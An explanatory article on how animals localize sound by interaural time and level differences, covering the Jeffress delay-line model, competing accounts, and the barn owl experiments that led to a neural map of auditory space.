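# Barn owl sound localization and the Jeffress model: did having the theory first speed up finding the circuit?

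## How can two ears locate a sound by timing?

Sound localization is the ability to tell where a sound comes from. Light from different directions lands on different parts of the retina, but the inner ear sorts sound by frequency, so the brain has to work out direction, largely by comparing the signals at the two ears. In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a neural circuit that could compare arrival times, using nerve fibres that delay a signal and neurons that respond to simultaneous inputs. Forty years later Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described a similar circuit in the brainstem of the barn owl, but recordings from mammals eventually contradicted much of Jeffress's model. Few neural circuits were predicted in such detail before they were found, so this is a useful case for asking whether publishing a theory in advance speeds up the search.

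### Two differences between the ears

The azimuth of a sound is its horizontal angle from straight ahead, so a source in front of the listener is at 0° and one directly to the side is at 90°. Sound from a source on the right reaches the right ear first, and the difference in arrival time is the interaural time difference (ITD). The sound is also more intense at the right ear because the head partly blocks it on its way to the left ear, and the difference in intensity is the interaural level difference (ILD).

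The head casts a useful sound shadow only when the wavelength is short compared with the head's width. A 500 Hz tone has a wavelength of 69 cm, about four times the width of an average human head, so the wave bends around the head and leaves almost no interaural level difference (ILD), as Hartmann explains in *How We Localize Sound* (1999). At 4000 Hz the shadow is substantial. The physicist Lord Rayleigh had described the head shadow some thirty years before he found that he could easily localize steady tones of 128 and 256 Hz, so the result surprised him. He concluded in 1907 that the ear must detect the difference in phase between the two waves, which for a pure tone is equivalent to a difference in time. Headphones later let experimenters vary the interaural time difference (ITD) while holding the ILD at zero. Listeners hear the sound move left or right as expected, although it seems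 to be inside the head.

### From head width to microseconds

A simple formula connects the ITD to azimuth. Treat the ears as two points a distance d apart, with nothing between them, and suppose that the source is far enough away for its wavefronts to arrive as flat, parallel sheets. When a wavefront from azimuth θ touches the nearer ear, it still has to travel a further distance of d sin(θ) to the other one. (The line between the ears is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle, and the extra path is the side opposite the angle θ.) Dividing by the speed of sound, c, gives the delay:

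ITD = d sin(θ) / c

The ITD is zero for a source straight ahead and reaches its maximum, d/c, at 90°. Hartmann uses a radius of 8.75 cm for a human head, so d is 17.5 cm. With sound travelling at 344 m/s, the formula gives 509 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) at 90°, 254 µs at 30° and 9 µs at 1°. For a small head with ears 3 cm apart, it gives 87, 44 and 1.5 µs at the same angles.

Real ITDs are mostly larger than the straight-line formula predicts, because sound has to travel around the head. For wavelengths much longer than the head, Hartmann uses the formula for diffraction around a rigid sphere of radius a, which is 3a sin(θ)/c, or one and a half times the straight-line value. This raises the human maximum to 763 µs, the ITD for one degree near the midline to 13 µs, and the maximum for the 3 cm head to 131 µs. The correction shrinks as frequency rises. In the high-frequency limit,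 the ITD is 14% below the low-frequency value at the side and 33% below it near the midline, according to *Anatomical limits on interaural time differences* (Hartmann and Macaulay, 2014). The 33% reduction cancels the factor of one and a half, so the straight-line formula holds for high-frequency sounds nearly straight ahead. In other cases it underestimates the ITD by up to a third.

### The physiological range

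An animal's physiological range is the set of ITDs that its head can produce. Larger heads produce a wider range because sound travels a greater extra distance to the far ear. Some authors report the range as the largest ITD on one side and others as the full span from far left to far right, so confusing the two causes a twofold error.

Leibold and Grothe (2015), in *Sound localization with microsecond precision in mammals*, give the range of time differences between the ears as about 250 µs for gerbils, 500 µs for cats and 1.4 milliseconds for humans. These must be full spans covering both sides, because Tolnai, Beutelmann and Klump (2017), in *Exploring binaural hearing in gerbils (Meriones unguiculatus) using virtual headphones*, put the gerbil's range at 130 µs to either side. Benichoux, Fontaine and colleagues (2015), in *Neural tuning matches frequency-dependent time differences between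 the ears*, give about 350 µs for the cat. *Behavioural sensitivity to binaural spatial cues in ferrets* has acoustic measurements for ferrets, macaques and humans, and Grothe and Pecka (2014), in *The natural history of sound localization in mammals*, give a figure for a small bat.

| Animal | Largest ITD on one side (µs) | Full span (µs) | Source | Leibold and Grothe's figure (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
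| Bat | 50 | 100 | Grothe and Pecka | – |
| Gerbil | 130 | 260 | Tolnai and colleagues | 250 |
| Ferret | 210 | 420 | *Behavioural sensitivity to binaural spatial cues in ferrets* | – |
| Cat | 350 | 700 | Benichoux and colleagues | 500 |
| Macaque | 400 | 800 | *Behavioural sensitivity to binaural spatial cues in ferrets* | – |
| Human | 646 | 1,292 | *Behavioural sensitivity to binaural spatial cues in ferrets* | 1,400 |

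The gerbil and human figures agree well enough. The review's figure for cats looks low, and 640 to 700 µs is safer because *Spatial Stream Segregation by Cats* gives about 320 µs on one side for an 800 Hz sound.

In birds, the time difference depends on more than head width. An air passage connects the two middle ears, and sound that leaks through it can enlarge the difference. Grothe and Pecka report that in young chicks the largest time difference is about 100 µs at 2 to 4 kHz but up to 180 µs at low frequencies.

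A small range of time differences between the ears makes localization harder, since each degree of azimuth corresponds to fewer microseconds. Carr and MacLeod (2010) write in *Microseconds Matter* that humans and barn owls have about the same resolution, roughly 2°, even though the owl's head is smaller.

### Fine timing from slow neurons

Locating a sound by timing requires nerve fibres that preserve the timing of the sound. The fibres that leave the inner ear do this by phase locking, which means that each fibre fires near the same point in the sound wave's cycle, though it may skip some cycles. If a 500 Hz tone, which repeats every 2000 µs, reaches the right ear 200 µs before the left, impulses in the right auditory nerve will tend to run 200 µs ahead of those in the left. The brain can compare these impulses, although it could not compare the sound waves directly.

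The comparison is surprisingly precise. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, but trained listeners can detect a change in ITD a hundredth as long, roughly 10 µs. This is close to the best that people can do. *Spatial Stream Segregation by Cats* cites human thresholds from 9 to 45 µs, depending on training, and about 25 µs for cats. *Web-based psychoacoustics* reports thresholds of about 28 µs for 200 people tested over the internet with 500 Hz tones.

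An impulse can mark a moment more precisely than its own duration, just as a long whistle can have a sharp start. But a single fibre is still not accurate enough. According to *Time Is of the Essence*, the timing of impulses in one mammalian auditory nerve fibre varies by about 100 to 200 µs. The usual explanation is that the brain pools many fibres. Averaging n independent impulses divides the random error by the square root of n, so a hundred impulses would reduce an error of 150 µs to 15 µs. Hartmann cites statistical estimates that only 6 to 40 neurons are needed in each third-of-an-octave frequency band.

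### Why a pure tone is ambiguous

Phase locking leaves the ITD of a pure tone ambiguous. Every cycle of the tone is the same, so a circuit that compares phases cannot match each cycle at the left ear to the corresponding cycle at the right. If the tone has frequency f, an ITD produces the same phase difference as that ITD plus or minus any whole number of periods, 1/f. For example, a 1000 Hz tone has a period of 1000 µs. If it reaches the right ear 400 µs early, its steady part is identical to that of a tone that reaches the *left* ear 600 µs early, and a human head can produce both delays.

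Phase can indicate the wrong side when half a tone's period is shorter than the largest ITD on one side. Hartmann and Macaulay calculate that, for a human listener, phase indicates the correct side at every azimuth only below 655 Hz. At 1000 Hz, it indicates the wrong side whenever the source is more than 45° from straight ahead. By the same calculation, Tolnai and colleagues' largest ITD of 130 µs gives a limit near 3800 Hz for a gerbil.

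Tolnai and colleagues produced the ambiguity in gerbils. They trained six animals to run to the left or right arm of a Y-shaped platform, depending on where a sound seemed to come from. They then played tones from two loudspeakers, with signals calculated so that each ear heard only the sound meant for it, which let them present ITDs larger than a gerbil's head can produce. As the ITD grew past the natural range, the animals' choices cycled between left and right, as expected if they were using phase.

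People cannot detect the ITD of a pure tone above about 1450 Hz. In 1999 Hartmann regarded this cutoff as an excellent solution to the ambiguity, because no cue is better than a misleading one. He and Macaulay later tested the idea and found that it fits badly. People are most sensitive to ITD between 700 and 1000 Hz, where tones from far to the side are already ambiguous, and the cutoff would make sense only if adult heads were about half their present size. Phase locking in the human auditory nerve probably continues well above the cutoff (indirect estimates run from 2 to 8 kHz), so the limit seems to arise where the brain combines signals from the two ears.

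Most natural sounds contain many frequencies, which removes much of the ambiguity. The false matches fall at different ITDs for different frequencies, while the true ITD is the same, or nearly the same, for all of them. A circuit can therefore identify the true ITD by adding up the evidence across frequencies, as barn owls do. The University of St Andrews tutorial *Auditory Localization by ITD Analysis* illustrates this method.

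### The pathway in birds and in mammals

In birds and mammals, the timing signals from the two ears come together in the brainstem, after one relay on each side. A "nucleus" in the names below is a cluster of nerve cells.

| Stage | Birds | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Sound becomes nerve impulses | Cochlea | Cochlea |
| A relay on each side preserves the timing | Nucleus magnocellularis | Cochlear nucleus |
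| Signals from the two ears first meet for timing comparison | Nucleus laminaris | Medial superior olive (MSO) |
| The result goes on to the midbrain | Inferior colliculus | Inferior colliculus |

The brain compares the timing of the two ears' signals early in the auditory pathway. The MSO is only three synapses (junctions between nerve cells) from the sound receptors, as Benichoux and colleagues note. Each side of the brain has a nucleus laminaris or an MSO.

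Grothe and Pecka argue on evolutionary grounds that the two columns describe different circuits. Eardrums that pick up airborne sound evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and of mammals, about 210 to 230 million years ago. The ancestors of birds were mostly large and heard low frequencies, for which ITD is the useful cue. Early mammals were small and heard high frequencies, for which ILD is more useful. On this account, mammals came to use ITDs later, with circuits that had evolved for another purpose. If that is right, a discovery in an owl's nucleus laminaris is a reason to look for the same thing in a cat's MSO, but not much evidence that it will be there.

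Mammals also differ from one another. In *Individual variability in the nuclei of the human superior olivary complex*, Farid, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025) describe the brainstem region that includes the MSO as laid out differently in humans than in other mammals.

### What would count as explaining the circuit

Neuroscientists have several times set out criteria for a circuit explanation of a behaviour, which Parker (2022) summarizes in *Neurobiological reduction*. The explanation must identify the neurons involved, their direct connections and the functional properties of the cells and synapses, then use these to explain the behaviour. For localization by ITD, these criteria amount to five requirements.

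- Cells: there must be neurons that receive signals from both ears and whose firing depends on the ITD.
- Connections: someone must trace the axons (the fibres that carry impulses) from each ear's relay to those neurons.
- Delays: if different neurons prefer different ITDs, something inside the brain must offset the delay outside it, and by the right number of microseconds. Carr and MacLeod estimate that impulses travel at about 7 m/s in the relevant axons of a living gerbil. At that speed, an offset of 130 µs takes about 0.9 mm of extra axon, which an anatomist can look for.
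- Readout: later stages of the brain must extract the direction from the neurons' activity. It could lie in which neuron fires most, or in how strongly a whole population fires.
- Effect on behaviour: interfering with the neurons should change where the animal locates the sound, in a way that the proposed circuit predicts.

Researchers can meet the first demand without coming close to meeting the last two. In *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, Cariani and Baker (2025) distinguish the form in which information is available to a nervous system from how the system uses it, and hold that establishing a neural code takes causal evidence as well as correlation. The firing of a neuron in the MSO may vary predictably with ITD even though the midbrain relies on some other feature of the activity.

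Causal tests also have weaknesses. The standard method is to silence a neuron and see whether the behaviour disappears, then activate it and see whether the behaviour returns. Parker uses small model circuits to show how both steps can mislead. If a second neuron takes over when the first is silenced, the behaviour survives and the first neuron looks irrelevant. If neurons feed back on one another, changing one can disturb others that it does not contact, so an experimenter may credit the wrong cell. Errors in locating sounds after damage to an owl's nucleus laminaris would therefore support a proposed circuit much more strongly if their size and direction matched the prediction.

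## What did Jeffress propose in 1948, and what did his model predict?

Jeffress set out his circuit in a five-page paper, *A place theory of sound localization*. He proposed that the brain turns a difference in arrival time into a place, with each direction of sound producing the most activity at a different point along a row of neurons. He had no recordings of such neurons. According to Joris and Yin in *A matter of time*, researchers discovered neurons sensitive to ITD only in the 1960s. The mechanism was therefore "completely hypothetical" at first, as the University of St Andrews tutorial puts it.

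Jeffress wrote the paper around the time he was Hixon visiting professor at Caltech in 1947–48. Psychologists were then using headphones to study the benefits of having two ears beyond telling direction. Acoustics Today (2015) recounts that Ira Hirsh and J. C. R. Licklider each published such an experiment in 1948. They found that a tone or speech buried in noise becomes easier to detect, sometimes by 15 decibels, when its interaural differences are unlike those of the noise. Jeffress's paper dealt with the narrower problem of direction.

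Jeffress seems to have first placed the circuit in the medial geniculate body, a relay between the midbrain and the cortex, and then changed his mind, because in 1958 he published a letter titled "Medial geniculate body – a disavowal". The rest of his proposal could survive the change, since it concerns how the neurons are arranged and not which part of the brain contains them.

### From arrival time to place

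The circuit needs impulses that preserve the timing of the sound at each ear, and phase locking provides them. An axon from the left ear's side runs along a row of neurons and gives off a branch to each one. Impulses reach neurons further along the row later because the path is longer. An axon from the right ear's side does the same from the opposite end. Axons used this way are called delay lines. As Carr and MacLeod note, Jeffress drew equal path lengths from the two sides, but in birds and mammals the path from the far ear is much longer.

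Every neuron in the row therefore receives one branch from each ear, and it fires most when impulses arrive along both at the same moment. Neuroscientists now call such a neuron a coincidence detector. Jeffress called the operation "summation", according to Joris and van der Heijden in *Early binaural hearing*. An impulse from one ear brings the neuron partway to firing, and a second impulse adds to the first only if it arrives before the first one's effect has died away.

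The two delays cancel at the neuron where the impulses from both ears meet. When a sound comes from the right, the right ear's impulses have a head start, so they meet the left ear's impulses at a neuron far along the right ear's axon and near the start of the left ear's. The further right the sound is, the larger the head start and the further along the right ear's axon the impulses meet. The position of the most active neuron thus indicates the sound's direction, which makes this a place code.

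### When does a detector fire most?

Joris and Yin describe the 1948 model as qualitative, but the condition for peak firing takes only a line of algebra. Count an ITD as positive when the sound reaches the right ear first. Let L be the time that an impulse takes to travel from the left ear to a particular detector, and R the time from the right ear. If the sound reaches the right ear at time zero, the right ear's impulse arrives at the detector at time R. The left ear's impulse starts later, by the ITD, and arrives at ITD + L. The two coincide when ITD + L = R, or

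ITD = R − L

The right-hand side is the detector's internal delay. A detector fires most when this delay cancels the external delay, and the ITD at which this happens is its best ITD.

If impulses travel at 4 metres per second, an internal delay of 100 µs requires 0.4 mm of extra axon. Jeffress drew axons entering the row of detectors from both ends, so each step along the row lengthens one path and shortens the other. Neighbouring detectors therefore need to be only 0.2 mm apart for their internal delays to differ by 100 µs.

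For example, a row of five detectors with that spacing would be 0.8 mm long. The left ear's axon enters at detector A and the right ear's at detector E. The travel times below exclude the trip from the ears to the row, which takes the same time on both sides. A sound on the right reaches the right ear 100 µs before the left.

| Detector | Travel time from the left, L (µs) | Travel time from the right, R (µs) | Best ITD, R − L (µs) | Left impulse arrives (µs) | Right impulse arrives (µs) | Gap (µs) |
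|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 200 | +200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 150 | +100 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 150 | 50 | −100 | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| E | 200 | 0 | −200 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Detector B fires most because the impulses reach it together. If the source moves to straight ahead, C fires most instead. An ITD of 150 µs would excite A and B equally, so a later stage that compared neighbouring detectors could locate a sound more finely than their spacing alone would allow.

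### Why the array computes a cross-correlation

Real fibres fire many impulses, somewhat irregularly, so a detector's output depends on how often impulses happen to coincide. Suppose that the firing rate of the right ear's fibres at time t is x(t). The left ear's fibres have the same pattern later, x(t − ITD). If the impulses on the two sides are otherwise independent, the chance that both occur within the same brief moment is proportional to the product of the two rates. A detector whose internal delay is τ holds back the right ear's signal by τ relative to the left's, so its total count of coincidences is proportional to

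C(τ) = ∫ x(t − ITD) x(t − τ) dt

This is the cross-correlation of the two signals, a standard measure of how well one signal matches another after a shift of τ. It is largest when τ equals the ITD, because the two patterns then line up exactly. Each detector computes it for one shift, so the row covers many shifts at once.

Joris and van der Heijden show that the same curve describes both how one detector's firing changes as an experimenter varies the ITD and how activity is distributed across many detectors when the ITD is fixed. They illustrate this with impulse trains recorded during different repetitions of the same noise, shifting one train against another and counting the coincidences. For neurons that respond best near 500 Hz, a shift of 1 millisecond gives very few coincidences, and a shift of 2 milliseconds, about one period, gives a second peak.

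The calculation also shows that the peak can be shallow. If the firing rate on each side follows a 500 Hz tone as 1 + cos(2πft), reaching zero once per cycle, the count is proportional to 1 + ½ cos(2πf(ITD − τ)). In the five-detector example, A and C would reach 98% of B's count, D 94% and E 86%. To pick out B reliably, the brain would have to count many impulses, pool many neurons or start with more precisely timed impulses.

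Some neurons time their impulses more sharply than in this example. Researchers measure phase locking by vector strength, which runs from 0 for impulses spread evenly over the cycle to 1 for impulses that all fall at the same point. The example's smooth rise and fall has a vector strength of 0.5. Joris and van der Heijden report values up to about 0.9 in the auditory nerve. In some of the cells that relay the signal to the mammalian MSO, they report values close to 1 at frequencies up to almost 1000 Hz.

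Cross-correlation leaves a pure tone ambiguous. With a 2500 Hz tone, whose period is 400 µs, an ITD of +200 µs excites detectors A and E equally. Later versions of the model therefore use many rows, one for each frequency band. Joris and Yin describe a plane of neurons with frequency along one axis and best ITD along the other. This arrangement lets a later stage add up the evidence across frequencies.

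### What should experimenters find?

The model has several parts that experimenters can test separately, and some could be right while others are wrong. The first is that each neuron in the row detects coincidences, so it should respond strongly to both ears together at its best ITD and weakly at unfavorable ITDs. The timing of its responses to each ear alone should also predict its best ITD. If its impulses follow a click at the right ear by 5.2 milliseconds and a click at the left ear by 5.0 milliseconds, its best ITD should be 200 µs, with the right ear leading.

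The model predicts that axonal delays increase step by step along the row. Jeffress proposed delay lines from both ears, but Joris and Yin point out that a steep enough gradient of delays on one side is sufficient. Tracing the axons is not enough to test the prediction, because delay depends on conduction speed as well as length. For example, 0.4 mm of axon produces a delay of 100 µs at 4 metres per second, but only 57 µs at 7 metres per second.

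If the delays come from position along an axon, neighbouring neurons should have similar best ITDs, and an electrode moved along the row should record them in order. Joris and Yin treat this map as the model's central claim and the axonal delays as the mechanism behind it. A place code could work without an orderly map, as long as each neuron's output went to the right destination. Finding the neurons out of order would therefore be evidence against Jeffress's way of producing the delays, but the brain could still be using which neuron fires most to locate the sound.

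A further prediction concerns the frequency of the sound. An axon delays every impulse by the same number of microseconds, whatever tone produced it, so a neuron's best ITD should stay the same when the experimenter changes the tone. A neuron with a 100 µs internal delay should prefer an ITD of 100 µs at both 500 Hz and 1000 Hz. Some other mechanism might instead shift the signal by a fixed fraction of a cycle. A shift of one twentieth of a cycle is 100 µs at 500 Hz but only 50 µs at 1000 Hz. Both kinds of shift can be present in one neuron, and physiologists separate them by fitting

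best ITD = characteristic delay + characteristic phase / frequency

The characteristic delay is a fixed time, and the characteristic phase is a fixed fraction of a cycle. If axonal delay lines are the only source of internal delay, the characteristic phase should be zero in every neuron, apart from measurement error. Measuring the characteristic phase is one of the most useful tests of the model because an experimenter can do it in a single neuron without knowing where its inputs come from.

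The fifth prediction is that best ITDs should be spread across the physiological range, so that every direction has neurons that respond most strongly to it. *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* presents this as part of the model, and adds that most versions centre the best ITDs on zero to account for people's finer acuity straight ahead. Jeffress suggested a similar emphasis but did not specify a distribution. He also did not state that neurons tuned to different sound frequencies must share the same range of best ITDs, although later authors commonly assumed it. Data on the distribution therefore test the later versions more directly than the 1948 paper.

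Neurons with best ITDs outside the physiological range would not refute the model on their own. In a 1956 study, Blodgett, Wilbanks and Jeffress examined how people judge the side of a sound when its ITD is larger than any head could produce. Joris and van der Heijden cite it as evidence that listeners still hear such sounds to one side. They also cite evidence that people use internal delays of up to 2 or 3 milliseconds, several times the largest ITD that a human head produces. Such delays may help people pick out a sound from noise, because two overlapping sounds can briefly create large time differences between the ears.

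The model also makes predictions about behaviour. A louder sound should raise the activity of the whole row without moving the peak, so loudness should not change where a listener hears the sound. eLife's *How do we localize sounds?* singles out this prediction because a code based on total activity implies that loudness would change the perceived location. A long sound from one direction should also tire only the neurons that represent that direction, leaving the perception of sounds from distant directions almost unchanged.

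### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is inhibition. Every input in Jeffress's circuit is excitatory, so it makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire. Neurons in the mammalian MSO also receive inhibitory inputs, driven by both ears, which make them less likely to fire. Inhibition could affect when these neurons fire as well as how much. If inhibition from one ear arrives just before excitation from the same ear, it can cancel the early part of the excitation and delay its effect, which could give the neuron an internal delay without any extra axon. In 2002, *Inhibition in the brain plays a key role in sound localization*, in Physics Today, reported this possibility and noted that Jeffress's model had been the standard account for more than fifty years.

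The model also assumes that the signal at one ear is a delayed copy of the signal at the other. Joris and van der Heijden explain that this is rarely true outside the laboratory. Echoes and competing sounds add together differently at the two ears, so the ITD fluctuates, and different frequencies in one sound can have different ITDs. A cross-correlator still produces an output, but the 1948 scheme has no rule for deciding which of several shifting peaks corresponds to the source.

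### Von Békésy's earlier alternative

The Hungarian physicist Georg von Békésy had published a different account in 1930. He proposed that direction follows from the balance of activity between two populations of neurons, one excited more by sounds on the left and the other more by sounds on the right. As a source moves to the right, activity falls in the first population and rises in the second. No single neuron has to represent a direction, and the circuit doesn't need a map or axons of graded lengths.

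Von Békésy wanted to explain why people locate sounds most accurately straight ahead. He suggested that more neurons change their activity around that direction than around any other. A neuron's firing changes fastest on the slope of its response curve and hardly at all at the peak, so the neurons most informative about the midline must peak elsewhere. In Jeffress's scheme, by contrast, a source straight ahead produces the most activity in neurons whose best ITD is zero.

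The accuracy straight ahead is weaker evidence for von Békésy than it looks, because geometry explains part of it. Under Hartmann's formula for low frequencies, moving a sound source by one degree changes the ITD half as much at 60° to the side as near the midline. A listener equally sensitive to ITD at every azimuth would therefore still locate sounds better in front. Joris and van der Heijden report that human sensitivity to ITD falls only modestly as the starting ITD moves away from zero.

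Arnold Starr based his version of the two-population idea on recordings. In *Neurophysiological mechanisms of sound localization*, Starr (1974) pointed out that most auditory neurons respond to between 50° and 180° of space, a range more than ten times the smallest difference in direction that listeners can detect. He suggested that the information lies in the difference in activity between the paired auditory nuclei on the two sides of the brain, and that this difference helps to turn the animal towards one side. But broad responses do not rule out Jeffress's model, because its detectors can also respond broadly. In the five-detector example, the detector tuned furthest from the true ITD still reached 86% of the peak count.

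The proposals differ more clearly in how they handle loudness. Suppose a sound on the right produces 60 impulses in one population and 40 in the other, and a louder sound from the same place doubles both. The difference grows from 20 to 40, so a circuit that used only the difference would place the louder sound further to the right. The brain could avoid this error by dividing the difference by the total, which gives 0.2 in both cases, but that requires an extra step. In Jeffress's array, the peak stays in the same place when the sound gets louder.

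Later researchers revived von Békésy's idea as the two-channel code, which *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* contrasts with the delay-line model. The field had two hypotheses before anyone had recorded from the relevant neurons, but Jeffress's gave anatomists more to look for. Physiologists could compare the two by measuring the ITDs at which each neuron's response peaks and changes fastest. Jeffress's account predicts peaks throughout the range of ITDs the animal's head can produce, whereas von Békésy's predicts steep slopes near zero ITD and allows peaks outside that range.

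## How did owl researchers get from hunting behaviour to a map of auditory space?

The barn owl research began as a study of hunting. According to calculations from 1945 that Roger Payne cites in *Acoustic Location of Prey by Barn Owls (Tyto alba)* (1971), the places where owls hunt are often too dark for them to see a mouse. Payne wanted to know which other sense they used. Over the following decades, researchers moved from the owl's strikes to its head turns, then to neurons in its midbrain, and finally to the brainstem nuclei that supply input to those neurons.

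### Striking in the dark

Payne and W. H. Drury showed in 1958 that a barn owl can catch a mouse by hearing alone. They sealed a room against light and checked that it was dark by leaving photographic film on the floor for an hour. A hand-raised owl lived there for five weeks before they released a mouse into the dry leaves on the floor. For three nights the owl ignored the rustling, but on the fourth it caught the mouse on its first attempt. In 16 further strikes from at least 3.7 m away, it missed four times, never by more than 5 cm.

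The owl also struck a wad of paper that the experimenters dragged through the leaves. The paper had no mouse smell and was the same temperature as the leaves, so the owl could not have been using scent or body heat. When Payne and Drury put a cotton plug in one of the owl's ears, it flew towards the mouse but landed about 46 cm short. It caught the same mouse once they removed the plug. They tried this only once with each ear, but later experiments confirmed that barn owls need both ears.

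Payne later estimated the owl's accuracy by dragging a dead mouse with a leaf tied to it across bare sand and stopping as the owl took off. In its five misses, the owl was off by an average of 0.8° horizontally and 0.5° vertically. Payne left out the more than 200 successful strikes because the owl might have heard a chance rustle during its flight, and he called his figures crude.

He also played recorded rustling through a hidden loudspeaker. With the full recording, the owl missed in 23 of 44 trials, by an average of 2.9° horizontally and 2.5° vertically. When he removed all frequencies above 8.5 kHz, it missed in all ten trials, and the average errors rose to 5.8° and 7.2°. When he removed everything above 5 kHz, the owl refused to strike. High frequencies evidently mattered, but the loudspeaker reproduced them poorly, so he could not determine exactly which ones the owl needed.

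### An explanation based on loudness

Payne based his explanation on the asymmetry of the barn owl's ears. A flap of skin stands in front of each ear opening. In all six heads he examined, the centre of the left flap was slightly above eye level and that of the right flap slightly below it. To find out how this affected hearing, he placed the tip of a microphone tube where the eardrum had been in a dead owl's head, then played tones from many directions. At high frequencies, each ear was most sensitive near the owl's line of sight, and sensitivity fell sharply on either side. The right ear's pattern was 10–15° higher than the left's. A high-frequency sound from slightly above the line of sight is therefore louder in the right ear, and one from slightly below is louder in the left.

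Payne proposed that the owl turns its head until every frequency in the sound is as loud as possible in both ears, at which point it must be facing the source. He thought time differences probably helped too, but he left measuring each cue's contribution to later experiments.

In *How the Owl Tracks Its Prey*, Konishi (1973) tested Payne's theory with better control over the sounds. He trained three owls to strike loudspeakers beneath a floor of 100 padded plates, each with a switch that showed where the owl had landed. Noise between 5.5 and 9.5 kHz was enough for accurate strikes, and adding other frequencies did not improve them. The owls could also accurately locate noise between 6 and 8.5 kHz, although the theory required frequencies from 8.5 to 13 kHz.

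Konishi also objected that an owl could locate a sound without turning its head back and forth to find where it was loudest. In some trials he redirected a flying owl with a single burst of noise from a second loudspeaker. A 10-millisecond burst ended before the owl could begin to move its head, but the owl still turned in roughly the right direction. Its brain must have worked out the direction from that one sample by comparing the signals at the two ears.

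Konishi found little sign that the comparison involved timing. People locate low-frequency tones by phase, but his owls located a 3 kHz tone worse than tones between 6 and 9 kHz. He also compared sustained tones with series of short beeps. Each beep has a clear beginning and end, so an owl that relied on arrival times should have located the beeps better, but he found no consistent difference. He concluded that the owl did not seem to use phase, at least not the way people do. Within ten years his own laboratory had shown that ITD is the owl's cue for azimuth.

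### Measuring the head turn

A strike is an imperfect measure of hearing, because the owl can locate a sound correctly and still fly off course. Before it flies, a barn owl turns its head to face the sound. Its eyes are nearly fixed in its skull, so the direction of its head shows where it perceives the source to be. Eric Knudsen and Konishi decided to measure this head turn.

Floyd describes their method in *How the Common Barn-Owl (Tyto alba) Hunts in Darkness by Hearing*. The owl sat on a perch in a dark chamber lined to prevent echoes, with a small coil of wire on its head. Surrounding coils produced a magnetic field, and the signal in the small coil changed with the direction the owl was facing. Each trial began with a sound from a fixed loudspeaker, which made the owl look straight ahead. A second loudspeaker, on a semicircular track that kept it the same distance from the owl's head,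 then played a sound from a new direction. A computer positioned this loudspeaker and recorded the owl's turn, so the experimenters could run many trials without disturbing the bird.

The owls located sounds to within 1–2° in both azimuth and elevation. This agreed with Payne's rough figures, and the measurement did not depend on the owl's ability to fly straight in the dark. Floyd quotes Knudsen as saying that people do about as well in azimuth but three times worse in elevation.

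Measuring head turns also let Knudsen and Konishi separate horizontal errors from vertical ones. In 1979 they reported that, with pure tones, the horizontal error was about the same at every frequency from 1 to 8 kHz, but the vertical error grew sharply below 4 kHz. This probably explains why Konishi's owls had struck so inaccurately at 3 kHz. An owl that misjudges elevation lands too near or too far away even if its azimuth is right. Konishi had measured only the distance between the strike and the target, so poor vertical localization could have hidden good horizontal localization.

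Removing the stiff feathers that form the owl's facial ruff had a similar effect. The owls still located sounds accurately in azimuth but failed in elevation. They must therefore use at least partly different cues for the two coordinates.

With the right ear plugged, the owls turned too far down and to the left, and with the left ear plugged, they turned too far up and to the right. The vertical errors fit the asymmetry that Payne had measured, since weakening the right ear makes a sound resemble one from below. But the plugs also caused horizontal errors, so Knudsen and Konishi could not conclude that owls use loudness only to judge elevation. They concluded that owls find azimuth from both when a sound begins at each ear and how strong its frequencies are at one ear relative to the other. They thought the owl could use the frequency cue alone for a continuous sound, but less precisely.

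### A map built by the brain

Meanwhile, Knudsen and Konishi were using an electrode to record from single neurons in the owl's midbrain as they moved a loudspeaker around its head. By noting which positions made a neuron fire, they could map its receptive field, the region of space from which a sound excites it. Physiologists already mapped the receptive fields of visual neurons this way, by moving a spot of light.

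Some neurons responded only to sounds from one restricted region, and these became known as space-specific neurons. In 1978 Knudsen and Konishi reported that these neurons form a map. As they moved the electrode through the tissue, the receptive fields shifted in an orderly way, so neighbouring neurons responded to neighbouring directions. The map lies in the external nucleus of the inferior colliculus and covers both azimuth and elevation.

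The result was striking because the inner ear, unlike the retina, has no map of space for the brain to copy. The owl's brain must calculate each neuron's receptive field from the signals at the two ears and then arrange the neurons into a map.

The owl's map showed that its brain arrives at a place code, in which each direction has its own place, as Jeffress had also proposed. But it did not confirm his circuit. Jeffress's array gives only the horizontal direction, and he was describing the neurons that first compare the two ears, several stages before the map. The brain could in principle make that first comparison with von Békésy's two broad populations and construct a map from their activity afterwards.

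The recordings did not prove that the owl uses the map to locate sounds, either. One test is whether the neurons and the behaviour change together. In 1980 Knudsen and Konishi reported that plugging one ear shifts the neurons' receptive fields. Judging by its head turns, an owl with its right ear plugged hears a source straight ahead as too low and too far left, so a neuron that normally represents straight ahead should now respond to a source that is higher and further right.

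Stronger evidence came later. The map's neurons send signals to the optic tectum, a midbrain region that combines hearing with vision. Wagner, Egelhaaf and Carr (2024) recount in *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology* that electrically stimulating a site in the tectum makes the owl turn its head in the direction that site represents. Wagner reported in 1993 that damage to the auditory map impairs sound localization.

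### Earphones separate time from level

Moving a loudspeaker changes the ITD and the ILD together, so researchers cannot use it to tell which cue a space-specific neuron responds to. Andrew Moiseff and Konishi instead played sounds through earphones, which let them vary the ITD while holding the ILD constant, or the reverse. They could then compare the neuron's preferred values with the receptive field they had mapped using a loudspeaker.

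A space-specific neuron responded only when the ITD and the ILD were both close to the values that a real source in its receptive field would produce. The ITD set the field's horizontal position and the ILD set its vertical position. Each ITD corresponds to a roughly vertical strip of space and each ILD to a roughly horizontal band, and the neuron responds to sounds from the area where the two cross.

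Moiseff and Konishi tested behaviour as well as neurons, and in 1981 they reported that owls turn their heads according to the ITD of sounds played through earphones. Moiseff did not publish a fuller behavioural test of both coordinates until 1989, so in the early 1980s the case for ILD as the vertical cue rested mainly on evidence from neurons, ear plugs and the ruff.

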